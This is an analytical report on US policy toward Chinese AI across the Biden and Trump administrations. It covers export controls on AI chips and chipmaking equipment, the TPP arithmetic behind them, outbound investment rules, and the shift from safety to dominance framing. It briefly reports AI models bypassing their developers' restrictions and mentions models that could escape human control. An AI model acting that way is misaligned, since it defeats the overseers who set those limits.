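# Continuities in US policy on China and AI under Biden and Trump

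## The laws, agencies and lists behind US policy on Chinese AI

United States policy on Chinese artificial intelligence relies on a few tools. Export controls limit sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them to Chinese buyers. Blacklists cut off particular companies, and investment rules keep some American money out of Chinese technology firms. A small government unit also tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Presidents Donald Trump (2017–2021) and Joe Biden (2021–2025) created most of these measures, and Trump inherited them from Biden in January 2025. This report examines which measures survived that change of president and why.

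Early forecasts of US policy on Chinese AI were fairly accurate in outline but less so in detail. Before the 2024 election, the Foreign Policy Research Institute, in *Technology Policy*, expected the chip controls of October 2022 and the investment limits of August 2023 to continue whoever won. It also thought Trump might repeal the testing duties that Biden had placed on AI developers in October 2023, and he did. In mid-2025 the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argued in *Continuity in Competition* that continuity across two administrations had complicated any major reversal on technology. But that December Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell China its second-best model, the H200. Continuity therefore has to be assessed separately for each measure, and it depends a good deal on who runs the measure and what kind of law it rests on.

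### The agencies

Several departments administer US export controls. According to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a report for Congress (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey 2021), the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses), the State Department licenses munitions, and the Treasury administers the export restrictions that follow from sanctions. AI chips are dual-use goods, so the responsible office is Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exporters may send controlled goods only with a licence that BIS usually refuses.

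The Treasury's main tool against Chinese AI is the outbound investment rule, which since January 2025 has banned some American investments in Chinese technology firms and required investors to report others. The Pentagon evaluates licence applications that the other departments refer to it. It also keeps the 1260H list, a register of Chinese military companies operating in the United States that Congress requires by law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards laboratory inside Commerce, houses the AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

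The National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy across departments, sits above them. Its role in a rule is rarely public. But in November 2026, BIS released a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, and its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the Treasury and the NSC with both writing and directing the rule. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's official term for AI in documents from late 2026, regardless of a system's ability.) The agency that issues a rule may not be the one that wanted it, which makes it harder to predict who will defend the rule later.

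### Letters, orders, regulations and statutes

The weakest legal form is a statement by the agency itself, either a letter to a company or guidance on how it will apply a rule. Officials can withdraw either one within a day. In guidance of May 2026, for example, BIS told "bona fide" data-centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS had not defined a bona fide operator.

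BIS can act more forcefully by notifying a single company, in a confidential letter, that it now needs a licence for a certain export. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, as the *Harvard Law Review* explains in *Is Access to Fable an Export?* According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to firms that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, does not publish them, and often follows them with public restrictions.

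BIS can withdraw is-informed letters as abruptly as it sends them. In May 2025 it sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which make chip-design software. On 2 July, after Washington and Beijing had agreed to rein in their export curbs, BIS withdrew the letters "effective immediately", the companies told their investors and Export Compliance Daily (*BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies*, 2025). By the next day Siemens had restored full access for its Chinese customers, according to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025).

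A restriction imposed by letter on the American AI developer Anthropic lasted an even shorter time, from 12 to 30 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the letter had needed no review by other agencies, S&P Global (2026) reported. A legal-technology firm sued on 23 June, and a week later Commerce dropped the restriction but reserved the right to reconsider, according to Tech Policy Press's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Courts move more slowly than Commerce can impose and lift such restrictions, and a company that depends on BIS for its other licences has reason not to sue at all.

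An executive order is the president's written instruction to the executive branch. Any later president can revoke one with a signature. Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress can override an order by passing a law, but the president can veto that law, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Courts can strike down an order that exceeds the president's powers. Trump had ordered tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute on emergencies. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

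A regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes under powers from Congress and publishes in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It remains in force if a president revokes the order that prompted it, and the agency has to publish another rule to remove it. This takes most agencies many months because the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires them to publish a proposal and invite and consider comments, and lets people harmed by the rule challenge it in court. An interim final rule is faster because it takes effect immediately and the agency takes comments afterwards.

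The Congressional Review Act also gives Congress a faster way to overturn agency rules. Agencies must send each new rule to both houses and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, and Congress has 60 days to disapprove it under special procedures. If the president signs the disapproval, or Congress overrides a veto, the rule is void and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form" (the law firm Pillsbury, 2026). Presidents seldom sign disapprovals of their own administration's rules, so the act matters most just after an election, when a new president and a friendly Congress can void the previous administration's last rules. Congress did not use the act against Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, although the rule was a natural candidate because BIS published it five days before he left office.

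The Congressional Review Act covers more than formal regulations. In May 2026, GAO concluded that a Commerce press release counted as a rule because the department used it to announce that it would no longer enforce a regulation against anyone (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). But the act excludes measures that address one identified party, so it most likely wouldn't cover a letter to a single company.

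Statutes are the hardest to undo, because they end only if Congress repeals them, a court finds them unconstitutional, or they reach an expiry date set in the text. The Export Administration Act of 1979, for example, lapsed for the last time in 2001, and presidents then kept export controls in force by declaring a national emergency under IEEPA, as Fergusson and colleagues recount. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which now provides the legal basis for BIS's controls, has no expiry date.

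Biden ordered limits on outbound investment in August 2023, the Treasury turned the order into a regulation that took effect in January 2025, and Congress put the programme into statute in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). Congress has not done the same for chip controls. ECRA gives the president a permanent power to control exports and leaves him most of the choice about what to control, so a president can loosen the chip rules without changing the statute. Congress could take back some of that choice through a bill such as H.R. 6875, which the Congressional Research Service says would generally forbid licences for certain chips to China unless Congress approved the licence by law.

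### Why BIS can move so fast

BIS is mostly exempt from the slow procedure for issuing regulations. Under the U.S. Code's section on *Administrative procedure* for export controls, the APA's provisions on notice and comment and on judicial review do not apply to what officials do under ECRA, with two narrow exceptions. The president must notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees before amending the export regulations and explain why, but the section sets no waiting period.

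The 1979 act had a similar exemption, but its section of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, also declared Congress's intent that officials should, "to the extent practicable", publish export controls as proposals and hear comments before the controls took effect. The section that replaced it has no such clause.

BIS can therefore impose or lift a control overnight. It did both with the Affiliates Rule, which extended list restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed firms. BIS published the rule on 30 September 2025 and, on 10 November, suspended it for a year (Federal Register, 2025). On 5 November 2026, four days before the suspension was due to end, BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which moved the end date to 10 January 2027. It did so without the usual notice and comment process, which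 would have been hard to complete in four days, and said it had not considered the public comments already received on the original rule.

Despite the exemption, a litigant can still argue in court that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their authority under ECRA. But only someone with standing, the legal right to sue, can bring such a case, and few people with standing over chip exports want to. Trump imposed a 25 percent charge on H200 sales to China, for example, and there are serious arguments that ECRA forbids it. But the Congressional Research Service notes that a chipmaker that defeated the charge in court could also lose its export licence. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in January 2026, but asked only to see company records.

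The scope of the exemption is also unsettled. In June 2026, members of Congress wrote to Commerce about its controls on AI models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They cited another section of ECRA, which they read as requiring notice and comment and an interagency review before Commerce applies such a control generally. If they are right, controls on new technologies are harder to issue than controls on chips.

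### Three tests of continuity

Arguments over whether Trump continued Biden's policy often run together three separate tests:

- **Continuity in law:** the legal text stays in force.
- **Continuity in coverage:** the measure reaches as much as before, meaning the same goods, buyers and countries.
- **Continuity in practice:** officials apply it as they did before.

Suppose a hypothetical rule requires a licence to export underwater drones to a certain country. Under one president, officials refuse 95% of applications. The next president keeps the rule, covering the same drones and buyers, but tells the licensing office to approve any application with its paperwork in order. A year later, officials refuse 5%. The rule passes the tests of law and coverage but fails the test of practice, because exporters can now make most of the sales that officials used to block.

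Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but a year later GAO found it still legally in effect. BIS removed most of it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies could not safely ignore the rule during those eighteen months. Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their deals against it, because the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. The uncertainty also led companies to ask whether BIS still enforced a November 2023 licence requirement for chip sales to the foreign branches of Chinese firms. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that it did, as Baker McKenzie reports in *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

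In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement for the H200 but replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse applications with a case-by-case review. How much the requirement restricted exports then depended on how many licences BIS granted.

### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

- **13 August 2018:** Trump signs ECRA, the permanent statute behind BIS's export controls.
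- **October 2022:** The Biden administration issues broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking for China.
- **August 2023:** Biden orders limits on American investment in Chinese chips, AI and quantum technology.
- **October 2023:** Biden orders developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government.
- **January 2025:** The outbound investment rule takes effect, BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, and Trump returns to office.
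- **13 May 2025:** Commerce announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **30 September 2025:** BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule, which it suspends from 10 November.
- **December 2025:** The COINS Act becomes law, and Trump announces sales of the H200 to China.
- **15 January 2026:** BIS begins case-by-case review of licences for the H200 and similar chips.
- **June 2026:** Trump signs an order on voluntary review of AI models, and Commerce restricts two Anthropic models for 18 days.
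- **19 November 2026:** BIS restricts Chinese firms' remote use of AI chips and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **Early December 2026:** The Affiliates Rule remains suspended, and comments on the November chip rule stay open until 19 January 2027.

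## The change in stated purpose from AI safety to AI dominance

Biden presented his AI policy mainly as a way to protect people from a powerful technology, in Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) and a national security memorandum (October 2024). Trump presents his as a way to win a race, in Executive Order 14179 (January 2025), the AI Action Plan (July 2025) and a memorandum of his own (June 2026). The change was large for American developers and agencies but much smaller for China, because Biden's officials had already argued for the China measures on military grounds.

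### Biden's order and memorandum

In Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden wrote that AI held "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". He gave agencies eight principles. The first was that AI must be safe and secure. Several others concerned people whom AI might harm, such as workers, consumers and victims of discrimination, and one concerned American leadership. He did not mention China in the order's statement of purpose, its principles or its rules for large models. The closest he came was a promise to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

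The order placed its heaviest duty on companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to have Commerce collect regular reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could, for example, help amateurs make biological weapons, automate cyberattacks or escape human control. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In May 2024 the Foreign Policy Research Institute noted that no existing model had crossed the threshold, so the duty was meant for the next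 generation.

Competition was much more prominent a year later in Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), or NSM-25. Biden warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not act with "responsible speed". His first objective was for the United States to lead the world in developing safe AI. The others were to use AI for national security and to build international rules for it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, put "securing American leadership in AI" first when he summarised the memorandum on the day of its release, according to DLA Piper's *White House issues first-ever National Security Memorandum on AI*. *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024) called keeping the lead in the most advanced models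 vital for national security.

The tasks in NSM-25 served both aims. Biden told the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models (the most capable ones) before their release, to check whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department were to develop classified tests for cyber and nuclear dangers. Other agencies had to look for foreign threats to American AI companies, speed up permits for data centres and make it easier for skilled foreigners to come and work. Many of these tasks were due within 180 days, by April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

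### The military case for the China measures

Biden set his policy on chips and investment outside NSM-25. In November 2024, Soliman's *To counter China, Trump’s administration should build on Biden AI memo* argued that the memorandum had deliberately left out export and capital controls, though both were critical to containing China's technological rise. Biden's officials had already made the case for those controls elsewhere.

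Sullivan gave the clearest statement on 16 September 2022, in a speech at the Special Competitive Studies Project's technology summit (Boston Global Forum, 2022). The United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. Sullivan said this was no longer enough, and that in fields such as advanced chips the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Under the old standard, the government could let a rival buy better chips each year as American chips improved, whereas keeping the largest possible lead also required holding the rival back.

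BIS issued the first broad chip controls the following month. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the administration justified them by citing the military uses of AI, and predicted in that month's National Security Strategy that emerging technologies would "transform warfare". Biden gave similar reasons in August 2023 for his limits on investment, which covered AI software with military or intelligence uses. That December his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told companies that controls on China would stay in place. She was also considering controls on the "most sophisticated AI and all the products that flow from that".

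None of these arguments depended on AI being unsafe for Americans. Trump could have made the same arguments, and to some extent he had done so before Biden. His 2017 National Security Strategy listed AI among the technologies in which the United States had to keep its competitive advantage. Trump had also used safety language, in a December 2020 order on "trustworthy" AI in government.

### Trump's order, plan and memorandum

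Trump signed Executive Order 14179 three days after he revoked Biden's order. Its declared policy was to sustain and enhance America's global dominance in AI. According to the Federal Register, Trump told his advisers to write an action plan to reach that goal and to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The review left officials room to keep what they found useful. The order's wording was therefore milder than the account in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), which describes an instruction to terminate all of Biden's rules on advanced models.

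The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the three pillars of the resulting AI Action Plan as faster innovation, more infrastructure and leadership in international diplomacy. The White House wrote that the country was in a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and Klare identifies China as the main rival it had in mind. On the plan's opening page, which Chiang reproduces, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. The White House also named China more openly than Biden had, for example by promising to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that set rules for AI. But some of the plan's recommendations resembled Biden's policies, including stricter enforcement of the chip controls and government tests of frontier models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers. Both appear in the full text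 archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

NSM-25 stayed in force longer than the order that had commissioned it. Trump left it in place until 5 June 2026, more than sixteen months into his term, by which time most of its deadlines had passed. He then rescinded it and replaced it with the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or NSPM-11. His stated goal was a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He named no country, but accused America's competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. In its fact sheet, the White House described NSM-25 as outdated and full of "ideological mandates".

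NSPM-11 nonetheless repeats much of NSM-25. Like Biden, Trump ordered new high-security computing centres, standard methods for testing AI systems and closer study of foreign AI. He also ordered agencies to help companies protect their models from foreign theft, including "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. NSPM-11 omits two of Biden's priorities, international rules for AI and the entry of skilled foreigners. Most of the new material concerns suppliers. Agencies must buy from several companies, and no company may have the ability to switch off or alter a system the military depends on.

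### Tasks that continued and tasks that ended

| Task | Biden's reason | Trump's reason | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models for cyber and biological dangers | Public safety and national security | National security, especially cyber defence | Continues, still voluntary |
| Enforcing chip controls on China | Keeping AI from China's military | Denying computing power to adversaries and keeping the lead | Continues, with easier licensing for some chips |
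| Protecting American models from foreign theft | Keeping the lead | Keeping the lead | Continues |
| Watching foreign use of American cloud computing | Preventing cyberattacks | Stopping Chinese firms from getting round chip controls | A restriction on Chinese firms replaced a planned reporting duty |
| Reports from developers of large models | Safety and national defence | None | Ended in January 2025 |
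| Using AI policy to advance equity | Preventing discrimination | None; Trump treats it as ideological bias | Ended, and partly reversed |

Cloud computing policy is an example of an old concern given a new justification. In 2023 Biden told the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report any foreigner who used their computers to train a very large model. He relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks as the legal basis, and the aim was to gather information. The Bureau of Industry and Security went further in November 2026 by restricting remote use, which it said was necessary to stop Chinese firms from renting hardware abroad that they could not import.

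The tasks that ended were mostly domestic. The reporting duty came from Biden's order and ended with it. In July 2025 Trump barred the government from using AI models with what the White House called "ideological biases or social agendas", which nearly reversed Biden's policy on equity. Biden had also wanted workers to have a say in how employers used AI, but Trump gave agencies no comparable task in his 2025 order or his 2026 memorandum. The change of president would therefore have been much less noticeable at first to a Chinese chip buyer than to an American developer or civil rights lawyer.

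### The return of risk, and the new name

Trump's officials began to talk about risk again in the spring of 2026. In May, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change from innovation without guardrails. Klare attributes the shift to AI models that had bypassed their developers' restrictions and to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding flaws in software. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use also contributed.

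The change was uneven. On 21 May Trump abruptly called off the signing of an order on advanced AI, saying that the country was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Twelve days later he signed a revised version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in which he wrote that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but also brings "new national security considerations". This is close to Biden's "promise and peril", but it covers a narrower set of dangers, including hackers and foreign powers but leaving out discrimination and lost jobs.

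Readers of NSPM-11, signed three days later, disagree about whether it is part of this shift. Klare sees a more cautious government, because Trump required rigorous testing and banned unlawful surveillance. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays lip service to rights and that its purpose is to speed up adoption. Klare is right about testing, which Trump treats as a way to get systems that soldiers can rely on. EPIC has the better case on rights, because a ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what is already illegal.

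In September 2026 Trump changed the vocabulary again by ordering federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake and that he had polled his social media followers on the new name. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the order as a rebranding "amid calls to rein in its development".

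The new name does not change what the rules cover. Trump defined super intelligence using the existing definition of AI in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, which Biden used in 2023 and Trump used in NSPM-11. Existing rules and contracts keep the old term. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that the State and Energy departments have since mixed the two terms on their websites. Even Trump has hedged a little, saying in early December that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

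### Whether the stated purpose matters

The change in wording arguably matters because a policy's stated purpose determines what officials feel able to trade away. If the government withholds chips because China's military would use them, a payment from the seller does not reduce the danger. If the purpose is American dominance, officials can argue that sales help achieve it by earning money for American chipmakers and keeping Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 in return for a 25 percent charge fits this argument well.

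Trump's aim of "dominance" stayed much the same from January 2025 to November 2026, while his administration loosened restrictions on chip sales and then tightened those on remote access. The aim is vague enough to justify either policy. A continued emphasis on safety would probably not have prevented the H200 sales, because Biden had not based the chip controls on safety. Sullivan's standard of keeping the largest possible lead in chips would have been a greater obstacle, since it leaves little reason to sell China the second-best chip. Biden did not fully apply that standard either, since he let Nvidia sell China weaker chips designed to stay within his limits.

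The change in wording seems to have mattered more inside the United States. Biden treated the danger of large models as a reason to impose requirements on the companies that built them, whereas Trump used competition with China as a reason to leave those companies alone when he called off the signing in May 2026.

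## Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment

To keep China as far behind in chips as Sullivan wanted, officials had to define which chips China could not buy and stop Chinese factories from making their own. BIS issued rules for both purposes in October 2022 and revised them in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025. The second Trump administration has kept most of the rules' text but has let China buy some of the chips they cover.

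### How a chip comes to need a licence

An exporter has to establish what a chip is, how fast it is, where it is going and who will own it there. BIS's October 2023 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, sets out the basic method for doing this.

BIS classifies each kind of controlled product under a code, and AI chips fall under 3A090. This code covers graphics processors, such as Nvidia's AI chips, and several other designs that do similar work, so a company cannot avoid it by choosing a different type of chip. Computers that contain such chips have a separate code. BIS also added a ".z" paragraph to nine older codes, such as the one for encryption devices, to cover products that reach the same performance.

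The exporter then works out the chip's speed, which BIS measures as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Most of a neural network's computation consists of these operations. The formula contains a 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately on their datasheets. Bit length is the size of the numbers. A chip can usually handle twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones in a second, so multiplying by bit length makes the two speeds comparable. In BIS's own example, 600 trillion datasheet operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. A chip's TPP is its highest score at any bit length, excluding the faster speeds that makers advertise for "sparse" data,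 where the chip skips zeros.

BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors. Without this test, a buyer could have matched a forbidden chip by ordering several smaller ones.

BIS set these cut-offs for data-centre chips in October 2023:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for a sale to China |
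|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, usually refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, usually refused |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

Sellers of chips in the lower two rows had to notify BIS, and BIS and the other export control agencies then had 25 days to object. The code did not cover chips below 4,800 that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Chips of this kind above 4,800 could go to China with the same notice, so most gaming hardware was unaffected.

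The October 2022 rule applied to China and Macau. A year later BIS extended the chip controls to other countries under US arms embargoes and to those it associated with security or missile risks, except close allies. Exporters then needed licences to ship to countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, though BIS's default was to approve them. Later rules added more countries.

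The last step is to check the buyer. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China counts as Chinese wherever it takes delivery, so a Singapore branch of a Beijing firm needs a licence too. BIS adopted this test after reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. When BIS confirmed the test in May 2026, Trump's officials disputed whether it had ever had a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Even a much slower chip can require a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List or intends a military use.

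Nvidia designs its chips in California but has most of them made in Taiwan. BIS regulates such foreign-made goods through a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or tools. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so BIS can also regulate chips that no American company designed.

### The sums for three Nvidia chips

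Nvidia's published speeds, without the sparse-data bonus, give these results. The H100 figures are for its fastest standard version.

| Chip | Operations per second at 8 bits | TPP | Silicon area | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 624 trillion | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 trillion | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 |
| H20 (2023) | 296 trillion | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 |

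The datasheet figures already count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so they don't need to be multiplied by the 2 in the formula. The A100 exceeds the 4,800 threshold by about 4%, which suggests that BIS set it with that chip in mind. The H100's score is more than three times the threshold.

Nvidia made the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule, using the same silicon as the H100 with much of its computing power disabled. The H20's performance score of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. Because the score is above 1,600, the chip must also stay under a performance density limit of 3.2, and its density is 2.9. If Nvidia had fitted the same performance onto a chip smaller than 740 mm², the H20 would have exceeded that limit. The density limit therefore gave Nvidia a reason to use a large, expensive chip inefficiently.

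The TPP formula also leaves out memory. The H20's memory runs at about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the original H100. Training a large model depends heavily on calculation, but answering users' questions with a finished model often depends more on how quickly the chip can read its memory. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but rather good for running them. The second Trump administration imposed a separate licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025.

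### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt to design around the limits. Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and had a data link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had essentially the same computing power as the A100 and H100 but links of 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 from November 2022 and the H800 from March 2023, until the October 2023 rule barred both. BIS found at that time that chips outside its 2022 definition offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, and it removed the link test.

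BIS had put the first rule into force almost immediately and taken comments afterwards. Companies complained that the performance formula was ambiguous and that they had no time to prepare. BIS accepted the first complaint but mostly rejected the second, replying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on chipmaking machines and supercomputer parts. About seven months of legal H800 sales similarly let buyers stock up on those chips, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024.

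The October 2022 rule also restricted the supply of American goods to Chinese plants that made any of three types of advanced chip: logic chips (processors) at the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, DRAM memory with features of 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. American citizens and permanent residents needed a licence to support such plants, even where no American product was involved. In the 2023 rule, BIS discouraged people from giving up their citizenship to keep these jobs and warned that they might not get back into the country, which suggests that some engineers had considered it.

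### Dutch and Japanese machines

US controls on chipmaking equipment would have achieved little alone, because only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most important machine in an advanced chip plant. This machine, the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuits. In 2018 Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered one, and the Dutch government issued an export licence.

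The first Trump administration tried to stop ASML from delivering an EUV machine to China. Reuters reported in January 2020 that officials had looked at blocking the delivery directly. But American law then covered a foreign machine only if American parts made up more than 25% of its value, and a Commerce audit found that this one fell short. Officials instead tried to persuade the Dutch government. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and White House officials gave Rutte's team an intelligence report during his visit in July 2019. The Dutch let the export licence lapse, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Biden therefore inherited a diplomatic understanding rather than a rule, and his officials built on it.

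SMIC could still buy ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines, and it used them to make a 7-nanometre phone processor by exposing each layer of the chip several times. The processor appeared in a Huawei handset in August 2023. Biden had secured Dutch and Japanese agreement in early 2023 to restrict more equipment. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's better deep-ultraviolet models in September.

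Two slightly older ASML models remained outside the Dutch controls. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) covered them by dropping the 25% test for certain lithography machines bound for advanced Chinese plants, so that any American content was enough to bring a machine under US controls. The US rule in effect brought Dutch controls into line with Washington's when the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models in September 2024.

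### High-bandwidth memory and the foundry rule

Biden's last large package came on 2 December 2024, a month after Trump won the election. BIS added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to its controls. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. The restriction applied to stacks with a data rate above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every HBM stack then in production. This partly covered what TPP missed, because Chinese companies could design AI processors but bought most of their HBM from South Korea.

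BIS wrote two new foreign direct product rules in the same package. One covered foreign-made chipmaking equipment bound for China, but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries with comparable controls. The other applied to particular companies on the Entity List. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS added 140 companies to the list that day, ten of them for helping Huawei make advanced chips, and applied the second rule to 16 new and existing entries. China quickly responded with export controls on materials that chipmakers need.

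The firm noted that this was the third straight year with a major chip rule and doubted that the pace would slow under Trump, several of whose nominees wanted tougher controls. The pace did slow. BIS's major rule of autumn 2025 was the Affiliates Rule, which it suspended within six weeks.

The Biden administration published one more rule after an embarrassing failure of its export controls. In October 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, China's best-known AI chip, and found silicon made by Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but it had made the parts for another Chinese company, Sophgo, apparently without knowing where they would end up. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later put the number of Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) that TSMC had made at more than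 two million.

BIS published the *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) on 16 January. It presented the rule as help that foundries (factories making chips to other companies' designs) and packaging companies had requested. The main effect was to reverse the burden of proof. A foundry now had to presume that any advanced logic chip it made was a restricted data-centre chip, whatever the customer said. It could set the presumption aside if BIS had approved the designer, or if the designer met BIS's conditions for "authorised" status. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company had to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 54 billion in the A100. Phone-chip designers could easily meet this limit, but it would have been harder to meet for a front company ordering Ascend parts.

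### What changed after January 2025

Trump's officials abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry rule, which BIS had published only a day later. In November 2026 they tightened the foundry rule in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Chip designers now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption if they, or their parent companies, are in a country where AI chips need a licence. BIS said it wanted oversight of companies in such countries that use chip factories elsewhere.

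Some of the burden falls on allies. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean trade newspaper, describes the use of approved packaging companies as a "fast track", which BIS has largely closed to stop Chinese firms from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries. The article warns that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies may suffer. This seems plausible, since the rule that closed the fast track also added Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries to those where AI chips need a licence, and honest designers there will face more paperwork.

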